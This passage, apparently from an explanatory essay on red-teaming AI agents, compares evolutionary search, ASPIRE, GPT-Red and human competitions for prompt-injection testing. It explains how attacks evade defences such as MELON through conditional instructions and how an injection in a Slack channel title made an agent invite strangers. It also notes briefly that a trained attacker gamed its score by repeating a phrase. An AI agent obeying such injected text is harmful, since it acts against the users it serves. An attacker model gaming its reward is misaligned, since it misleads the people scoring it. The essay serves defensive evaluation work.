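| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The stored attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, but the search broke the undefended model in 75% of scenarios, using a median of 58 queries in those scenarios. A team that replayed only the stored attack would have wrongly concluded that the undefended model was safe.

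Other attacks did at least as well. The search raised the attack success rate against MetaSecAlign from 5% to 96%. Reinforcement learning succeeded in 98% of jailbreak cases against RPO, all jailbreak cases against Circuit Breakers, and every case that Nasr and colleagues tried against StruQ.

The main finding of *The Attacker Moves Second*, that attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, depends partly on the model behind the defence. The paper also states that the prompting defences add no robustness, which seems too strong. With GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting cut the search attack's success rate from 75% to 47%, and a gap that large would rarely arise by chance across 80 scenarios.

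An adaptive attacker has two advantages, a strong search and knowledge of the defence, and the results for MELON show the effect of each. Against MELON on Llama-3.3 70B, the search broke 76% of scenarios without any information about the defence. Some injections happened to trigger the harmful call only in the run with the user's real request. When the mutator was given information about how MELON worked, it wrote conditional instructions that a model would ignore while summarising, so the masked run did not make the harmful call, and the rate rose to 95%. The email assistant's developers already have conditional instructions among their construction classes, but they would have to choose the right condition.

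Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar defences, which plan the task before reading untrusted data, because the attack would fail by design in most of the chosen scenarios. They add that these defences suit only some tasks. The results therefore give little evidence about defences that restrict the agent with ordinary code.

### People and search on the same scenarios

The competition and the evolutionary search shared 29 scenarios. At least one person broke every one of these scenarios, while the search broke 20 (69%).

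Pooling the results of hundreds of people explains much of this gap. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best broke 75%, and the search did better than the other two. The search also ran only once per scenario, and Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would improve its results substantially.

The 100% figure also does not measure how often individual submissions failed. In the competition's MELON challenge, between 0.0% and 2.4% of submissions succeeded, depending on the model. Both figures can be true because even a 1% success rate makes at least one success very likely among hundreds of independent submissions.

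Success rates per submission are a poor way to compare defences. For five of the six models in the PromptGuard challenge, submissions succeeded more often with the detector on than off. The detector probably didn't help the attackers. Participants differ in skill, and they often submit variants of a text that has already worked, which raises the rate.

### ASPIRE: choosing the scenario as well as the wording

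In all these tests the user task and the injection task stayed fixed while the attacker changed the text. He and colleagues argue that this is no longer enough against recent models. Their tester, ASPIRE, also chooses the harmful consequence, the method of injection and the environment where the text appears. It works in rounds:

1. Before the first round, it reads the agent's tool descriptions and draws a graph of possible routes, from places where outside text can enter, through the tools that read it, to actions that could do harm.
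2. A language model called the Explore expert proposes tests of unconfirmed consequences and uncertain routes. Another, the Exploit expert, repairs near misses and checks whether a confirmed attack also works by other routes. Each proposes up to eight tests per round.
3. A further model writes the hostile text for each test, along with an ordinary user request that should lead the agent to read it.
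4. After the run, rules check whether the agent called the relevant tool with suitable arguments and whether the effect occurred. A language model helps to interpret unclear runs, but ASPIRE confirms a vulnerability only if the rules are satisfied and the log links the hostile text to the consequence.
5. The result updates the graph. For instance, the agent may have read a hostile calendar entry in four of four tests but sent an email in only two.

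Eight rounds allow at most 128 tests. With Gemini-3.7-Flash as both attacker and target, 52.4% of ASPIRE's tests in AgentDojo's environments succeeded. The rate was 54.1% when the agent planned and acted in separate steps. With other attacker models, or in the environments of AgentDyn, a newer benchmark, the rate against the same target was between 15.9% and 44.6%. The success rates of VeriGrey, AgentXploit and a free-form attacker (an agent that could probe the target without ASPIRE's graph) never exceeded 0.7%.

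In one successful test in a Slack workspace, the whole injection was in a channel's title. The channel had no messages, but the agent read email addresses in the title and invited strangers to the workspace. A fuzzer that varied only the text of messages would have missed this.

With only the Exploit expert, ASPIRE had a higher success rate than with only the Explore expert, but it found far fewer unique vulnerabilities (working combinations of consequence, method and environment):

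| Version of ASPIRE | Tests that succeeded, AgentDojo | Unique vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

He and colleagues also repeated the search with three defences, one at a time:

| Defence | Tests that succeeded, AgentDojo | Tests that succeeded, AgentDyn | Unique vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 37.8% | 96 |
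| Spotlighting | 45.9% | 36.3% | 89 |
| MELON | 51.0% | 30.6% | 78 |
| PIGuard | 42.0% | 29.8% | 84 |

Of the defences, PIGuard lowered the attack success rate most, but MELON removed the most vulnerabilities. All six injection methods still worked against every defence. The search chose new tests each time, so small differences may be due to chance or to the search taking a different direction. In AgentDojo's office tasks, the attack success rate even rose from 35.4% to 47.7% when Spotlighting was on.

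### Whether ASPIRE's comparison is fair

ASPIRE wrote its own user tasks, while the fuzzers had to work with fixed ones, so the gap between 0.7% and 52.4% is less decisive than it looks. In one of He and colleagues' examples, the hostile text is an action item in a calendar entry. The user asks the agent to review the schedule and handle any follow-ups, so an agent that does what the entry says is nearly doing what the user asked.

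The email assistant has little reason to send anything when an employee asks it to summarise supplier messages, but it has a good reason to send an invoice to a new address when asked to deal with whatever suppliers are waiting for. Sending it would still be a real failure, because the employee has not approved that address. But this failure is easier to cause, and some actions counted as successful attacks might be ones the user had reasonably delegated.

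ASPIRE could also choose which consequences its attacks aimed for, so it could move from hard goals to easy ones. Its Exploit expert returns to attacks that have already worked, which raises the share of successful tests without finding anything new. If each of the seven domains had one full run, about 410 successful tests found the 96 unique vulnerabilities, or roughly four successful tests per vulnerability.

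The choice of request probably isn't the whole explanation. When He and colleagues removed the graph, ASPIRE's success rate fell to 0.0% in all seven domains. If that version could still write its own requests, doing so was not enough to make the attacks succeed. However, a rate of zero may mean that the tests no longer put the hostile text where the agent would read it. Running VeriGrey on ASPIRE's requests and goals, or ASPIRE on VeriGrey's, would be a much clearer test.

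The measures differ too. VeriGrey's own evaluation counted injection tasks that succeeded at least once within a budget, which averaged about 11 runs per task. If He and colleagues kept that budget, a success rate of 0.7% of runs could mean success on as many as 8% of injection tasks. That is still far below the 67.8% they measured for VeriGrey on the older Gemini-2.5-Flash. The higher result at least confirms that their copy of the fuzzer worked.

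### When a team's fuzzer finds nothing

The email assistant's developers should use the same control by running their fuzzer against an older model behind the same code. If the fuzzer finds nothing there either, it is probably broken. If it succeeds on the old model and fails on the new one, the new model resists that kind of attack on those requests, and the developers should widen the search before they conclude anything more.

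Property-based tests make this easy, because a rule such as the one on recipients applies whatever the request or the attacker's goal. The generator can draw the employee's request from a list that runs from "summarise these" to "deal with these" without changing the oracle. It can also move the hostile text to attachment names, contact details and calendar entries.

Developers should also look at where failed tests stopped. In their work on ASPIRE, He and colleagues don't treat its failed attempts as proof of security. ASPIRE's successful attacks used 60 of the 61 tools that read outside data, but only 52 of the 90 tools that change something. The other 38 may be safe, or the search may not have completed the steps needed to reach them.

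### How developers report robustness

A single attack success rate from an AI developer also means little without the number of attempts behind it. Damianakis and Psounis cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon in support of reporting that number. According to them, the Anthropic card also includes a warning that a model can do well on known attacks and remain vulnerable to new ones. Yet both companies also replay a fixed set of attacks from the IPI Arena competition, so readers have to check whether a low success rate comes from a replay or from an attacker who could adapt.

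*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes an attacker of the same name that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning, using about as much compute as some of its largest post-training runs. The attacker is allowed to change one tool reply, or a few files that the user has not specially protected. It drafts an attack in a file, tries it on the target, and reads the transcript before revising the attack. It sometimes also sees the probability the target gave each token, which an outside attacker often can't obtain.

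OpenAI trains the attacker and several defending models together. The attacker receives a reward when an attack succeeds within the stated limits, and a defender receives one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. Attacks that break the limits receive no reward, which matters because trained attackers exploit weak scoring. In the StruQ tests, the attacker that Nasr and colleagues trained learned to repeat a phrase many times, which raised its score but gave them little information about the defence.

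Wallace and colleagues report success as the share of test cases broken at least once within a given number of queries. In an experiment with an untrained attacker model, they compared refining one attack over several queries with making the same number of independent attempts. Refinement broke more cases, and the gap widened as the number of queries increased. Two attackers that each make 100 attempts can therefore differ considerably in strength, depending on whether they refine their attacks.

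People beat the automated search in the earlier tests by Nasr and colleagues. On scenarios from a 2025 public competition, GPT-Red found more working attacks than the human participants. The attackers, targets and budgets differed, so the results don't conflict, but they suggest that people's advantage is not permanent.

In its announcement of GPT-Red, OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it trained against GPT-Red, had one-sixth as many failures on its hardest benchmark of direct prompt injections. This ratio doesn't show how often the model still fails, since the failure rate could have fallen from 60% to 10% or from 0.6% to 0.1%. In a direct injection, the attacker is the person typing the prompt, so the figure also doesn't measure how an agent handles hostile email.

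These results use different units:

| Attacker | Target | What the rate counts | Budget | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search by Nasr and colleagues | Defended 2025 models | Scenarios broken, of 29 | 800 queries each | 69% |
| All competition participants | The same | Scenarios anyone broke, of 29 | Usually fewer than 500 people each | 100% |
| ASPIRE | Gemini-3.7-Flash | Individual tests | Up to 128 tests per run | 52.4% |
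| Google's adaptive attacker, as Damianakis and Psounis report it | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Scenarios broken | 150 attempts each | 40% |
| Climbing the Hill | Qwen3.6-35B | Scenarios broken, of about 950 | 41 attempts each, after training | 84.1% |
| AutoPI, rewriting a seed | Qwen3.6-35B | Scenarios broken, of about 950 | 601 attempts each | 68.2% |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison, since both attackers had the same target and scenarios. Damianakis and Psounis set the budgets by computing power because 601 attempts by AutoPI used less of it than 41 by Climbing the Hill, including the latter's training. With equal numbers of attempts, the trained attacker would have looked even stronger but would also have used far more computing power. The table can't be used to rank the targets because, for instance, AutoPI's much lower success against Claude Haiku 5.5 was measured on a smaller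 sample of scenarios.

### The case for fuzzing and the case against

Fuzzing is cheap and fast enough to repeat. ASPIRE costs between $0.23 and $2.00 per confirmed vulnerability, according to He et al., and an AutoPI attempt takes about 0.6 seconds on one graphics processor. By contrast, the competition's prizes alone cost $20,000, and few companies could afford a training run on the scale of GPT-Red's.

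Many teams can't use the strongest attackers, whatever their budget. Damianakis and Psounis knew of no public code for GPT-Red, ASPIRE or the evolutionary search by Nasr and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues designed VeriGrey for an agent's own developers, users and other stakeholders, who can run the same user task as often as they need. With VeriGrey, a team doesn't need a specialist to write each attack, but somebody still has to choose the properties to test.

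Others can also check a fuzzer's results by rerunning the saved inputs or scoring them with a better oracle. A competition is much harder to repeat because the participants change and learn. Rerunning saved inputs may still not reproduce a result if a company has changed or retired the model it hosts.

Being able to repeat a campaign matters most when the model changes. Damianakis and Psounis report an example from Anthropic's system card, in which training a model to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to follow instructions in text that the user had pasted. A nightly campaign that covers both kinds of input could catch such a change by the next morning, while a team could hardly hold a competition for every update.

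OpenAI says that its internal automated red teaming found a new class of injections against the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas, and that this discovery led to a security update. Because that system had OpenAI's resources behind it, the case is better evidence for automated testing in general than for a small team's fuzzer.

Others argue that security depends on the strongest attacker, so only a serious attempt to break a defence counts as evidence. Nasr and colleagues hold a version of this view. They assume that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power, and they don't consider a defence secure if a cluster of processors can break it in a day. In their experience, defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break. They also warn developers against training defences specifically to stop automated attacks, since a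 defence can learn to stop one attacker and remain open to others.

This standard is right for a public claim that a defence is robust, but a company also needs to know how many attempts an attack takes. An attacker targeting the email assistant has to send real emails, and each failure gives the company a chance to notice. Raising the number of attempts needed from 13 to 110 could therefore reduce the harm, even though a patient attacker would still get through. A fuzzer can measure that kind of improvement with little effort.

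Well-resourced tests can't prove that a defense works either. Nasr and colleagues say that the most an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". Their search missed nine of the 29 scenarios that people broke. If it missed the same share of breakable scenarios elsewhere, one search that found no attack would cut the odds that a scenario is breakable only by a factor of about three.

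The email assistant's developers could run the fuzzer after every change and arrange a manual attack before launch. Nasr and colleagues recommend that people who propose a defence spend some time trying to break it themselves, because they know where its weak points are. But these people are also likely to miss attacks they didn't consider when designing the defence, so the developers should also give outsiders the design, a working copy of the assistant and several days. If an outsider's attack succeeds, the developers can add it to both the fixed suite and the generator, so that the next campaign tries variants of it.
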